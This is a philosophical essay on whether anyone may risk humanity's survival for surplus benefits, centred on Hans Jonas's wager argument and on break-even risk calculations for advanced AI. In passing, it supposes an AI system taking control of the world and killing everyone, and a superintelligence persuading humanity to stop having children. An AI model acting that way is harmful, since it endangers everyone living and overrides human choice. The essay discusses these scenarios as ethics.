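# Risking human survival for a better future: the argument that surplus benefits cannot justify it

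## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Some projects could greatly improve human life but might also end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Whether anyone may undertake such a project is an ethical question, though writers on it also use ideas from economics and decision theory (the study of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain). Physicists faced a version of this question before the first nuclear test in 1945. In 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument against taking such risks. Much of the recent literature is about advanced artificial intelligence.

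### The parts of a gamble

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi ride with two close family members. As the taxi approaches a canal, the bridge begins to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

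Four lives, including the driver's, are at stake. The stake is total because the people in the car would lose everything they have and could not make up the loss later. The chance of disaster is one in a hundred, and the prize is five minutes. If the passengers refuse, they wait for the ship and arrive slightly late, which is no hardship. The driver controls the car but asks the passengers first.

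Any of these parts can change while the others stay fixed. Suppose one passenger is bleeding badly and the hospital is on the far side of the canal. The stake and the odds are the same, but the passenger may die without the jump, and jumping no longer looks mad. Or suppose the driver jumps without asking because he wants to reach his next customer on time. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) sorts the people concerned in a risky decision into three roles, which can overlap: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit, and those who decide. In Häggström's taxi everyone has all three roles. When the driver jumps for his own convenience, he alone benefits and decides, and his passengers are only exposed to the risk.

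### What changes when the stake is humanity

Häggström's real subject is OpenAI's decision in August 2025 about whether to release its model GPT-5. He thinks this decision has the same structure as the taxi case, because it weighs a useful product for many millions of customers against some chance that an AI system takes control of the world and perhaps kills everyone. The number of lives at risk grows from four to eight billion, but he grants that the possible benefit grows too, since a widely used technology might do far more good than saving five minutes in a taxi. The larger stake therefore does not settle the matter by itself. Häggström claims that the possible loss still exceeds the hoped-for gain by many orders of magnitude.

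Unlike the passengers, humanity does not know its odds. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that, strictly, only textbook cases such as fair dice count as decisions under risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no historical precedent or close analogy from which to infer the probability of an AI catastrophe, commonly called p(doom). It lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 stood at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate for extinction by 2100 was about one in six, with about ten percentage points from AI. Dario Amodei, who runs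 the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10 to 25%, according to Häggström. These people are not all estimating exactly the same event, but the highest figure is still more than a thousand times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from different views of what AI is, since experts who see it as a controllable tool give lower estimates than those who see it as an agent beyond control.

An action can be risky even when nobody knows the odds of disaster. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought ignition very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that ignition was impossible. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) nonetheless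 counts Trinity as the first man-made risk of this kind, because the people deciding had to act on what they knew at the time and could not rule the disaster out. He later compared the situation to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion, where going in is unsafe even if the cave turns out to be empty.

Humanity also cannot learn from losing a gamble on its own survival. If a taxi crashes into a canal, other drivers hear of it, the city puts up a barrier, and after enough crashes somebody can work out that the chance of dying is 1%. When everyone's survival is at stake, as Bostrom puts it, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." The odds are unknown partly because calculating a failure rate requires a record of past failures, and nobody would survive this kind of failure to record it.

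Häggström also observes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission. In Hansson's terms, everybody is exposed to the risk, a large but uncertain number would benefit, and a few people decide. Häggström thinks the unknown odds, the larger stakes and the lack of permission each give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

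His comparison leaves out a difference that favors taking the risk. The passengers lose only five minutes by refusing the jump, but people may lose much more by refusing a powerful technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers AI far more capable than any human. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares our situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient. Without it, the patient has perhaps several months to live, and the daily risk of a fatal attack slowly rises. No option is safe, so the patient has to compare the risks.

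### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. This use of the term comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. For a single person, he counted death as a "terminal" outcome, along with permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison, which cripple a life for good. An existential catastrophe is the equivalent for humanity.

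*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that illustrates the idea with numbers. Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war leaves 80 million survivors. If they die as well, the war is an existential catastrophe. If their descendants eventually rebuild, it is not one, although it is still by far the worst event in history.

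Some existential catastrophes leave survivors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of a war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Another example is a totalitarian regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Greaves counts extinction as catastrophic only if it comes early, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway.

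### Expected value and break-even risk

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not quite cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Suppose a perfect cure is worth 100, partial relief 90, and John's death −100. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has an expected value of 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better for John.

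The same multiplication gives expected deaths, which are 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 for the taxi. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calculates this figure and takes it very seriously, but he declines to base a prohibition on it alone.

Break-even risk turns the calculation round. It is the probability of catastrophe at which taking a gamble is exactly as good as refusing it. Call the value of winning W, the value of refusing R and the value of losing L. A gamble with probability p of disaster has the expected value (1 − p) × W + p × L. Setting this equal to R and solving for p gives

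p = (W − R) / (W − L).

The numerator is how much better winning is for the gambler than refusing the gamble, and the denominator is how much better winning is than losing.

Suppose Jill had a fourth drug that usually cured patients completely but occasionally killed them. Its break-even risk would be (100 − 90) / (100 + 100), or 5%. For the taxi, suppose each passenger has forty years left to live and treats five minutes saved as five minutes of extra life. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the break-even risk is roughly one in four million. The risk the driver offers is about 42,000 times higher. Bostrom makes the same kind of calculation for AI. In one of his more modest cases, people have 40 years left on average without the new technology and 60 with it, unless it kills everyone at once.

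| Gamble | Value of winning | Value of refusing | Value of losing | Break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect but sometimes fatal drug | 100 | 90 | −100 | 5% |
| Jumping the bridge | 40 years and 5 minutes | 40 years | 0 | about 1 in 4 million |
| A technology that adds 20 years of life | 60 years | 40 years | 0 | about 33% |

People in the second and third rows stand to lose the same 40 years, but the break-even risks differ by a factor of more than a million, only because the prizes differ in size. The value of refusing matters just as much. If the people in the third row had only 20 years left without the technology, the break-even risk would double to 67%.

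The formula doesn't account for who decides, so it gives the same answer whether or not the driver asks. If winning is better than refusing and the loss is a finite number, the break-even risk is always above zero. Anyone who would forbid such a gamble at any odds must therefore hold that no finite number can represent the loss, or appeal to something other than expected value.

### Whose lives count

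To quantify the loss of humanity, we must know whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, we judge an act by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who may never exist also count. Parfit's war examples show how much the two views can differ.

The step from peace to the 99% war means 7.92 billion deaths, and the step from there to the 100% war means 80 million more. Someone who counts only people already alive will find the first step about a hundred times worse than the second. An impersonal view also counts the future people whose lives the second step prevents. Bostrom (2013) estimates their number at 10^16 or more, assuming Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If the survivors of the 99% war would have recovered fully, the second step is more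 than a million times worse than the first on this view. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater, but believed most people would say the first was.

The choice between the impersonal and person-affecting views greatly changes the size of the loss, but it does not determine whether a person will favour caution or boldness. Bostrom's two papers fit the natural expectation that the impersonal view leads to caution and the person-affecting view to boldness. In 2013 he counted future lives and concluded that reducing existential risk should dominate any impersonal concern for humankind. In 2026 he counted only existing people and found that even a high risk from AI is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to the later paper, Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he and others care about, and never mentions consent. But his own case against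 the gamble does not depend on future generations. In his 2025 essay he calls them "an impractical detour", because the prospect of AI killing everyone now alive seems to him reason enough to stop.

### Three forms of the question

The broadest form of the question is whether anyone may put humanity at stake, for any purpose and at any odds. Jonas is usually cited for the view that no one may. *technology philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in human action.

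A narrower question is whether anyone may risk human survival to improve people's lives when refusing the risk would still leave them with acceptable lives, as drug A leaves John with slightly troublesome skin. The possible gain is a surplus benefit, meaning one beyond what people need. Someone who answers no can still allow some risks to human survival, namely those taken for a purpose other than improvement.

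The remaining question is whether anyone may risk human survival to avert something terrible. In that case, refusing to take the risk would also mean disaster or a serious chance of one, as it would for the passenger bleeding in the taxi.

It is often unclear which of the last two forms a real project takes. Bostrom's example of the heart patient is meant to show that refusing superintelligence would leave people dying of a condition it might cure. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is acceptable, including its length, will see the same project as a gamble for improvement. The two sides could agree about the odds, the stake and the prize but disagree about whether to go ahead, because they disagree about how bad it is to refuse.

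## Jonas's argument against staking humanity for progress

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) argued that nobody may risk humanity's survival in order to make human life better. The argument appears in "The Element of Wager in Human Action", a short section of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), which he first published in German as *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979). About a page later in the same section, he concluded that nobody may risk humanity's survival for any purpose. This broader claim is more famous, but the case against risky technology requires only the narrower one.

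### From the 1972 lecture to the book

Jonas worked on Gnosticism (an ancient religious movement) and the philosophy of biology before he began writing on ethics in earnest in the late 1960s, with essays on medical experiments and the redefinition of death (Theis 2019, *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*). The idea behind the book appears in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas 1972), a lecture he gave in Los Angeles in September 1972. He argued that modern technology has changed human action so deeply that ethics has to change as well.

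Jonas began with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at man, who crosses the winter sea, snares birds and ploughs the earth year after year, yet the earth remains "unwearied". In this picture, people can do great harm to one another and cities can rise and fall, but nobody can damage the natural order. Jonas thought that all earlier ethics had tacitly assumed this. Its rules, such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself", concern people who live at the same time and deal with each other, and nobody held a well-meaning person responsible for unintended effects far in the future.

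According to Jonas, technology has made this picture false. Its effects spread over the globe, may be irreversible, and add up, so that each generation acts in a situation for which experience has not prepared it. People's power to act has also outgrown their power to predict. Earlier moralists could take for granted that human beings would exist to have duties. Jonas thought that ensuring this had itself become a duty. His simplest wording of it is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

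Jonas could not derive this duty from Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether you could will, without contradicting yourself, that everyone act on your principle. He pointed out that we can think of humanity coming to an end without contradiction. We can also think, without contradiction, of people today securing their happiness by means that prevent later generations from existing. The duty therefore had to rest on something other than consistency. "And here is where I get stuck," Jonas told his audience in 1972, because he could not say what that was.

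In the lecture, Jonas said that being unable to foresee what a technology will do is a reason for restraint. But he did not say how strong a reason it is, or whether a large enough possible benefit could outweigh it. One of his examples was the hope that biology might postpone death indefinitely. This would grant one of humanity's oldest wishes, but a world with very few deaths could have only very few births, and hardly anyone in it would be young. Jonas asked whether this would be a gain but did not answer. His argument about wagers, which is not in the lecture, is firmer for cases where humanity itself is at stake.

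The book found many readers in Germany, where, Theis writes, people were becoming aware of ecological and nuclear dangers. The environmental movement adopted it as a standard work, though Theis thinks its members read it selectively. Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reports general agreement that Jonas laid the principle's theoretical foundation. The principle is roughly that people may restrict a dangerous activity before anyone has proved the harm.

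### The five steps

Nobody fully controls the results of an action, so Jonas regards every action as partly a wager. He then asks what a person may stake.

Jonas considers the rule that people may stake only what belongs to them, and finds it unworkable because human lives are so entangled that almost anything one person does affects someone else. Doing nothing affects other people too. Everyone who acts therefore takes on some guilt, and can foresee part of it. Jonas leaves it to applied ethics to decide how far one may knowingly endanger the interests of others. He offers no general principle and excludes only frivolity, such as staking something large for a trivial end. People have some right to be frivolous with their own good, and even with their own lives, but they lose it once the wager includes somebody else. Häggström's taxi driver would break even this mild rule if he jumped the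 canal without asking in order to save five minutes.

Jonas applies a stricter rule when the stake is everything other people have, above all their lives. He forbids anyone from risking this for their own interests. Part of his reason is disproportion, since others could lose everything for the sake of one particular thing the agent wants. But he keeps the ban even when the agent's own life depends on the gamble, so a driver fleeing a murderer may not jump the bridge with unwilling passengers in the car.

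Jonas finds it hard to deny that a statesman, though acting on behalf of others, may stake his nation's existence in an extreme emergency. Some terrible decisions about war and peace are morally justified because the statesman risks the nation's whole future for the sake of that future. Jonas allows this only to avert a terrible future, never to gain a splendid one, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. A leader who takes a safe and tolerably prosperous country into a war for survival, hoping for a golden age afterwards, cannot claim that the war was necessary, even if his chances are good.

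Jonas argues that the great ventures of technology do not qualify for the statesman's exception. People undertake them to keep improving on what they have already achieved and, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on earth, not to save what exists or to remove something unbearable. They therefore risk losing what nobody can do without for the sake of something beyond what they need. The ban on staking everything that others have thus applies to these ventures, and Jonas notes that the others are now future people.

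The fourth step, which Jonas presents as a last addition to the case, is the first to say anything specific to humanity as a whole. Even a statesman who gambles with his tribe, city or nation knows that humanity and the living world will carry on if he loses. Jonas thinks that only their survival can make such great risks justifiable. It follows that a statesman may not use means that could destroy humanity, even to save his own nation. For example, a government facing conquest may fight a war that its country might not survive, but it may not use weapons that might end the human race.

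Jonas also argues that a statesman can at least hope the people he represents would endorse his decision, whereas nobody can count on future humanity to endorse its own nonexistence or an existence unworthy of human beings. He infers that humanity has an unconditional duty to continue existing, and promises to prove this later in the book. He writes that an individual's right to suicide is open to discussion, but that humanity has no right to suicide.

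The fifth step is the principle that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever be a stake in human action. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* reads "essence" as above all the capacity to act responsibly. Jonas concludes that even the possibility of such a loss is an unacceptable risk, and that people must give bad forecasts priority over good ones when the stakes are this high. He describes his procedure as the reverse of Descartes's, who resolved to treat everything doubtful as if it were false in order to find what is certainly true. Jonas wants to reach a decision, so he treats a doubtful catastrophe as if it were certain, provided that it is possible and of the right kind. He sees a likeness to Pascal's wager on eternal life but says that his own rule rests on duty, not on a calculation of gain.

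### The argument in numbered form

The first three steps contain a complete argument about technology.

1. Nobody may stake everything that other people have, unless the stake is in those people's own interest and serves to avert the greatest evil.
2. Whoever puts the existence or the essence of humanity at stake thereby stakes everything that other people have.
3. Some technological projects put the existence or the essence of humanity at stake.
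4. These projects serve to improve on what people already have, and not to avert the greatest evil.
5. Therefore, nobody may undertake these projects.

The remaining steps contain a separate argument with a wider conclusion.

6. Humanity has an unconditional duty to preserve its existence and its essence, so nobody may knowingly destroy either one for any purpose.
7. When an action might destroy either one, the person deciding must treat the destruction as certain.
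8. Therefore, nobody may put the existence or the essence of humanity at stake for any purpose.

Together with premise 3, line 8 also rules out the technological projects. Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusions. A project must meet both conditions in premise 1 to qualify for the exception, but meeting them may not be enough. Jonas writes only that averting the greatest evil *can* justify a total stake under some circumstances. A gamble to avert a terrible future might still be wrong if there is a safer way to avert it.

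The first argument is valid only if premises 3 and 4 are about the same projects. Jonas writes about technology in general. He may be right that people mostly develop it to improve their lives, but that would not show that every dangerous project has this aim. A column from the research institute IDOS, *40 years of "The Imperative of Responsibility"*, discusses gene editing, which some biotechnology experts say could increase the absorption of carbon dioxide. This example shows that people sometimes develop a technology to prevent harm, though gene editing of crops is hardly a gamble with human survival. Premise 4 therefore has to be checked for each project, and where it is false, the first argument does not apply.

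Checking premise 4 also requires knowing whether "serve" refers to what people intend or to what would happen without the project. These can differ, as when a company develops a vaccine purely for profit just before a plague. Jonas's wording is about why people undertake things, but his reason for the exception is that nobody can live with the greatest evil, which is true whatever their motives. The better reading of premise 4 is therefore that people could refuse the project and still avoid the greatest evil. On this reading, whether a gamble is justified does not depend on whether its motive is noble or greedy.

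Premise 1 rests on the contrast between the highest good, which people can live without, and the greatest evil, which they cannot bear. Much of what people hope to gain from technology lies between the two. A cure for a common cancer, for example, would not bring paradise, and the cancer is not the greatest evil that could befall a nation. Jonas permits staking everything only to avert the greatest evil, so his rule forbids staking humanity for such a cure. But his stated reason, that people can live without the highest good, fits this case less well, because patients who die of the cancer cannot live without the cure.

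In a later passage, reproduced in German in the University of Vienna's extract sheet *Hans Jonas*, Jonas calls for an ethics of preservation and prevention in place of one of progress and perfection. He warns that this ethics may demand greater sacrifices than any earlier effort to improve human life. The warning is compatible with his claim that people would give up only what exceeds their needs, since a large surplus can be painful to lose. But anyone defending premise 4 has to show that people would still have acceptable lives after the sacrifice.

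Premise 2 clearly applies to a project that kills everyone now alive, because it takes everything they have. Jonas, however, was thinking mainly of future people and of technologies whose effects slowly accumulate. If such a technology left the present generation unharmed but made everyone sterile a century from now, the people who would otherwise have come later would never exist, and it is hard to see what they would lose. Jonas writes, a few pages after the wager, that what does not exist has no claims and no right to come into existence. So premise 2 covers gambles that could kill living people or leave future people with a ruined kind of life, but for extinction without victims he needs the separate duty in premise 6.

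For the same reason, he cannot support that duty by appealing to what future people would agree to. People who never exist do not refuse their consent. Jonas also gives future people's wishes little authority. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books asks what would follow if our descendants did not mind losing their human dignity, and finds Jonas's answer a few pages later in the English edition, where he says we should consult "not our successors' wishes" but an obligation that stands above them and us. The remark about agreement in the wager section therefore illustrates how gambling with humanity differs from gambling with a nation, and Jonas has to prove the duty on other grounds.

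Premise 7 turns a duty to preserve something into a ban on risking it. Jonas needs some such premise because an unconditional duty not to destroy humanity does not by itself determine how much risk is too much. Parents, for example, have a duty to keep their children alive, but they may still drive them to school, which they could never do if they had to treat every possible crash as certain. Jonas does not apply premise 7 to ordinary life, where he thinks people may rightly ignore remote possibilities. He reserves it for dangers of apocalyptic size, and he distinguishes a well-founded possibility of disaster from a mere phobia.

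### The conditional rule and the absolute rule

Under premise 1, only a terrible future can justify a total stake, while line 8 forbids staking humanity whatever the reason. The two rules are consistent because line 8 removes the statesman's exception only when the nation he is gambling with is the whole of humanity. The table shows what they imply together.

| What the gambler stakes | Gamble for an improvement | Gamble to avert the greatest evil |
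| --- | --- | --- |
| A nation | The conditional rule forbids it | Neither rule forbids it |
| Humanity | Both rules forbid it | Only the absolute rule forbids it |

The kind of technological gamble Jonas had in mind belongs in the lower left cell. Even if he gave up the absolute rule, the conditional rule would still forbid the gamble. The absolute rule makes a difference only in the lower right cell, where people would have to risk humanity's survival to escape something terrible.

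The order of the text supports this reading, since Jonas reaches his verdict on technology at the end of the third step, before he says that humanity may not destroy itself. Yet he also presents the absolute rule as the principle he has been looking for, and writes that it forbids certain technological experiments. A reader who accepts this description will assume that his whole case depends on the rule.

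Readers also confuse the two rules because both concern staking a whole and both condemn the same projects. The third step is especially confusing. There Jonas applies the conditional rule to technology, whose possible victims are future humanity, and explains that technology doesn't qualify for the exception. This suggests that a technology that did qualify could be worth risking humanity for. He doesn't say until the next step that no purpose qualifies when humanity is at stake.

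People who know the book from extracts may also have seen only one of the rules. The Claremont Review of Books quotes the absolute rule in English but leaves out the exception that lets a statesman stake his nation. The University of Vienna sheet includes the passage about technology and the greatest evil but omits the sentence that states the absolute rule. A student who read only the sheet could reasonably think that Jonas would accept a gamble with humanity in an emergency, which the rule quoted in the review forbids.

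The conditional rule also requires weaker assumptions than the absolute rule. To accept it, one need only think that one person may not gamble away everything others have merely to improve lives that are already acceptable. People with very different moral views could agree to that. The absolute rule requires an unconditional duty that humanity exist, which Jonas tries to derive from a theory of nature and value. Theis thinks this metaphysical foundation is implicitly theological, and he regards it as both the distinctive feature of Jonas's ethics and its most problematic side. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, judges Jonas's proof untenable as it stands but believes that a repaired version succeeds.

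If the proof fails altogether, Jonas's argument no longer holds for the lower right cell of the table. It still holds for the lower left cell wherever living people, or future people who will exist anyway, could lose everything. This includes the gambles with advanced AI that Häggström and Bostrom discuss, because those gambles could kill people who are alive now.

The conditional rule is easier to challenge than the absolute rule because it depends on a judgment about what happens if people refuse the gamble. A supporter of the technology can dispute that judgment, as Bostrom does by comparing humanity to a heart patient. If refusing would leave people facing the greatest evil, only the absolute rule still forbids the gamble. Jonas anticipates the medical comparison and replies that a patient may sometimes choose a radical treatment that could kill him, but humanity may not take such a risk.

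The absolute rule is harder to evade, but it may be impossible to obey. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity, and the only means of deflecting it might do so too. People put humanity at stake if they use it, and they seem to do the same if they do nothing, since Jonas counts inaction as a form of action. Under Premise 7, they must also treat both disasters as certain, which makes matters worse. The conditional rule avoids this problem, at least if its exception can apply to humanity, because both conditions can be met and people may then choose the smaller risk.

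### The charge of pessimism

Jonas's rule gives bad forecasts priority over good ones, so readers could call him a pessimist. Just before the section on the wager, he replies that the greater pessimist is someone who thinks the present is bad or worthless enough to gamble away for a possible improvement.

Jonas replies that humanity as a whole has something to lose, unlike the proletarians of the slogan, who have nothing to lose but their chains. A desperate gamble makes sense for people in that position, because they have much to gain and little to lose. But evolution, on his account, has left human beings able to recognize truth, judge what is valuable and act freely. He argues that an inheritance that includes the ability to tell good from bad cannot be wholly bad, and that people can lose it. The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books therefore takes Jonas to be saying that the urge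 to improve the human lot whatever the consequences is itself unwarrantedly pessimistic.

This is a fair answer to the complaint, since Jonas expects the worst from certain gambles because he thinks well of what people already have. But he also accuses the gamblers of contempt for the present, which is true of only some of them. If losing everything counts as zero, then by the break-even formula a risk is worth taking only if refusing is worth no more than (1 − p) times as much as winning, where p is the probability of disaster. Someone who accepts a 25% risk must therefore think that life without the project is worth at most three-quarters as much as life with it. The accusation doesn't fit someone who accepts only a 1% risk, because they may think that life without the project is worth 99% as much.

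A person can accept a very high risk without being a pessimist. Suppose she thinks life today is excellent and the project would make it ten times better. By the formula, she should accept any risk up to 90%. She differs from Jonas in her hopes for the future, and perhaps in her willingness to calculate at all, but she may value the present as highly as he does.

Jonas needs another argument to answer her, and he gives one in the same passage. People can plan to improve their condition only because they can already judge what is better. If a project endangers that ability, they are staking what entitles them to make the plan. Jonas holds that their authority over their own future comes from this ability and does not extend to destroying it, and that no gain would be worth the risk.

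## What would be lost: humanity's existence and its essence

Jonas holds that nobody may risk humanity's existence or its essence. A disaster with a new technology might kill everyone, or it might leave descendants who live comfortably but can no longer take responsibility for anything. Philosophers disagree about how bad either outcome would be. Some hold that the end of humanity would be no loss beyond the suffering and early deaths involved.

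### Three views of extinction

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if people suffered or died before their time, but people disagree about whether the state would also be bad.

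On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process of going extinct. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the last people died peacefully of old age, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications. On further-loss views, being extinct is itself bad, because it rules out things that would otherwise have existed, such as happy lives or a finished science. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to the rest of nature.

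Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Nearly everyone in the three camps agrees the catastrophe gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, equivalence theorists think it stops getting worse, further-loss theorists think it suddenly becomes much worse, and pro-extinctionists think things improve.

These views imply different break-even risks. In the earlier example, a technology would raise people's remaining years of life from 40 to 60 unless it killed everyone. An equivalence theorist counts only the years of people now alive and gets a break-even risk of 20 / 60, or 33%. A further-loss theorist also counts the value of humanity's continuing, which people keep if they refuse the gamble or win it. If this is worth as much as 140 extra years for each living person, the break-even risk falls to 20 / (60 + 140), or 10%.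 For a pro-extinctionist, the added value is negative. The figures of 140 and −20 in the table are only illustrations.

| View | Value of humanity's continuing, in years per living person | Break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | 0 | 33% |
| Further loss | 140 | 10% |
| Pro-extinctionist | −20 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the technology does not benefit later generations. If it would improve their lives too, the further-loss theorist has to weigh a larger benefit as well as a larger loss, and may accept more risk than the table indicates.

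The last row is misleading about what pro-extinctionists would do. The philosopher David Benatar thinks humanity should die out, but only through people choosing not to have children, and he rejects any extinction that involves killing. Most pro-extinctionists agree with him, so they would refuse this gamble for the same reason they would refuse to commit murder. Torres mentions a few exceptions, such as a radical environmental group that has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens.

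Equivalence theorists need not be reckless either. Torres thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible, and possibly worse for its victims than an ordinary catastrophe of the same size, because they could not comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. Someone with this view can fully accept Jonas's ban on staking everything that living people have, but would disagree with him about an extinction in which nobody dies early. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, through good arguments and without coercion, that having children is wrong, so that humanity gradually dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would not object to this, whereas Jonas would think humanity had failed in its first duty.

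### A duty that humanity exist

Torres counts Jonas among the further-loss theorists, though the loss that concerns Jonas is that of moral responsibility, not happiness. In 1972 Jonas declared that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. As far as we know, only human beings can take responsibility for what they do, so if they disappeared, nobody would be left who could act rightly or wrongly.

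He thinks people owe this duty to "the idea of Man" rather than to future individuals. The sociologist Daniel Chernilo quotes the phrase in *Responsibility* (2017). This view avoids a difficulty with basing the duty on future people's rights. As Tiarsmith points out, a generation that leaves its successors a depleted world wrongs them, while a generation that depletes the world so thoroughly that nobody is born wrongs no one. A theory based on rights would therefore condemn the first generation and excuse the second, which did more damage.

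Tiarsmith takes a second difficulty from Parfit. A decision to use up resources changes which people are later born. Those who inherit the depleted world can hardly complain that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Jonas avoids both difficulties because the duty he describes is not owed to anyone in particular, but he then has to show that humanity ought to exist at all.

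Jonas begins with the fact that every organism keeps itself alive by exchanging matter with its surroundings. He takes this to mean that survival is one of the organism's purposes. Particular purposes can be good or bad, but he holds that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. He calls this an axiom and supports it only indirectly, by arguing that a person who rejects all purposes and seeks to be free of them has made that freedom a purpose.

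Jonas then argues that whatever is good in itself ought to exist. This "ought" becomes a duty only for those who gain power over the good thing. His model is the newborn child, whom the people nearby must look after simply because it breathes. Human beings have the capacity for purpose in its highest form because they can choose their own ends, and technology has now given them power over their own survival. They therefore have a duty to preserve humanity.

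Critics object that Jonas derives an "ought" from an "is": organisms strive to survive, but it does not follow that they ought to survive. Jonas replies that the rule against such derivations assumes that nature contains no values. If we first define what exists as valueless, no value can follow from it. Modern science describes nature this way, but he regards this as a choice of method that has come to be treated as a doctrine about reality. If living things really have purposes, a full description of nature already includes something of value.

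This is a reasonable answer to someone who just assumes that nature is valueless, but it does not prove enough for Jonas's argument. A tapeworm also strives to stay alive, which shows at most that its survival is good for the tapeworm. Nobody else has a reason to want tapeworms to exist. Tiarsmith raises a related problem about human beings. The capacity to choose purposes makes both murder and rescue possible, so it may be only a precondition of good action and not good in itself.

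Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, defends Jonas against the charge that he slips from facts to values by accident. On this reading, Jonas's argument is about values from the start, which makes it nearly a tautology, and its real weakness is that he relies on a rational metaphysics without establishing one. On either reading, Jonas starts from the claim that purposive life is good and does not prove it. In a later paper, Jonas appealed instead to the intuition that responsibility is valuable and admitted that this was no proof. Tiarsmith answers that an intuition cannot persuade anyone who lacks it.

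Tiarsmith thinks the duty can be justified without Jonas's philosophy of nature. He argues that if any moral principle is binding, we cannot be indifferent to whether anyone will exist to follow it. But some duties bind us without requiring us to ensure that there will always be occasions for them. For example, people must keep their promises, but they have no duty to ensure that people go on making them. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of why morality as a whole is different.

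Accepting the duty still leaves a practical problem, because helping people who cannot lead a fully human life today may use up resources that later generations will need. Chernilo asks how much the living may have to sacrifice and complains that Jonas ends up favoring the future over the present.

### Why contented descendants could still be a loss

For Jonas, the reason humanity should exist also determines its essence, or what it must be like. If humanity should exist because it can bear responsibility, then the existence of descendants who could not do so would not fulfil the duty to ensure that humanity exists, however many of them there were.

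He accepts that people may change. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he writes that the task is to keep open the possibilities that come with being human, not to perpetuate "a particular image of man". Our descendants could have different customs and beliefs, and perhaps different bodies, without losing their essence, but they would lose it if they could no longer judge how to live and answer for their choices.

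In his 1972 lecture, Jonas suggested that this might begin with schools drugging children to make them willing to learn, or governments using implanted electrodes to calm aggressive people. He welcomed such methods for relieving the distress of mental patients, but feared that their use could easily spread to managing everyone who is inconvenient. He argued that each time we bypass "the human way of dealing with human problems", we take away some of a person's dignity, even if the person consents and suffers no side effects. For example, an electrode might stop two neighbors from quarreling, but it would not settle their dispute.

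Such a future could be a loss even if the people in it were content and did not complain, although such people are usually well off. To complain, a person must compare her life with a better one and think that somebody should have acted differently. Descendants without that ability would not complain whatever had happened to them, so their silence would not be evidence that they were well off. Bostrom made a similar judgment about individuals in 2002, when he counted permanent severe brain injury alongside death, without an exception for patients who feel cheerful.

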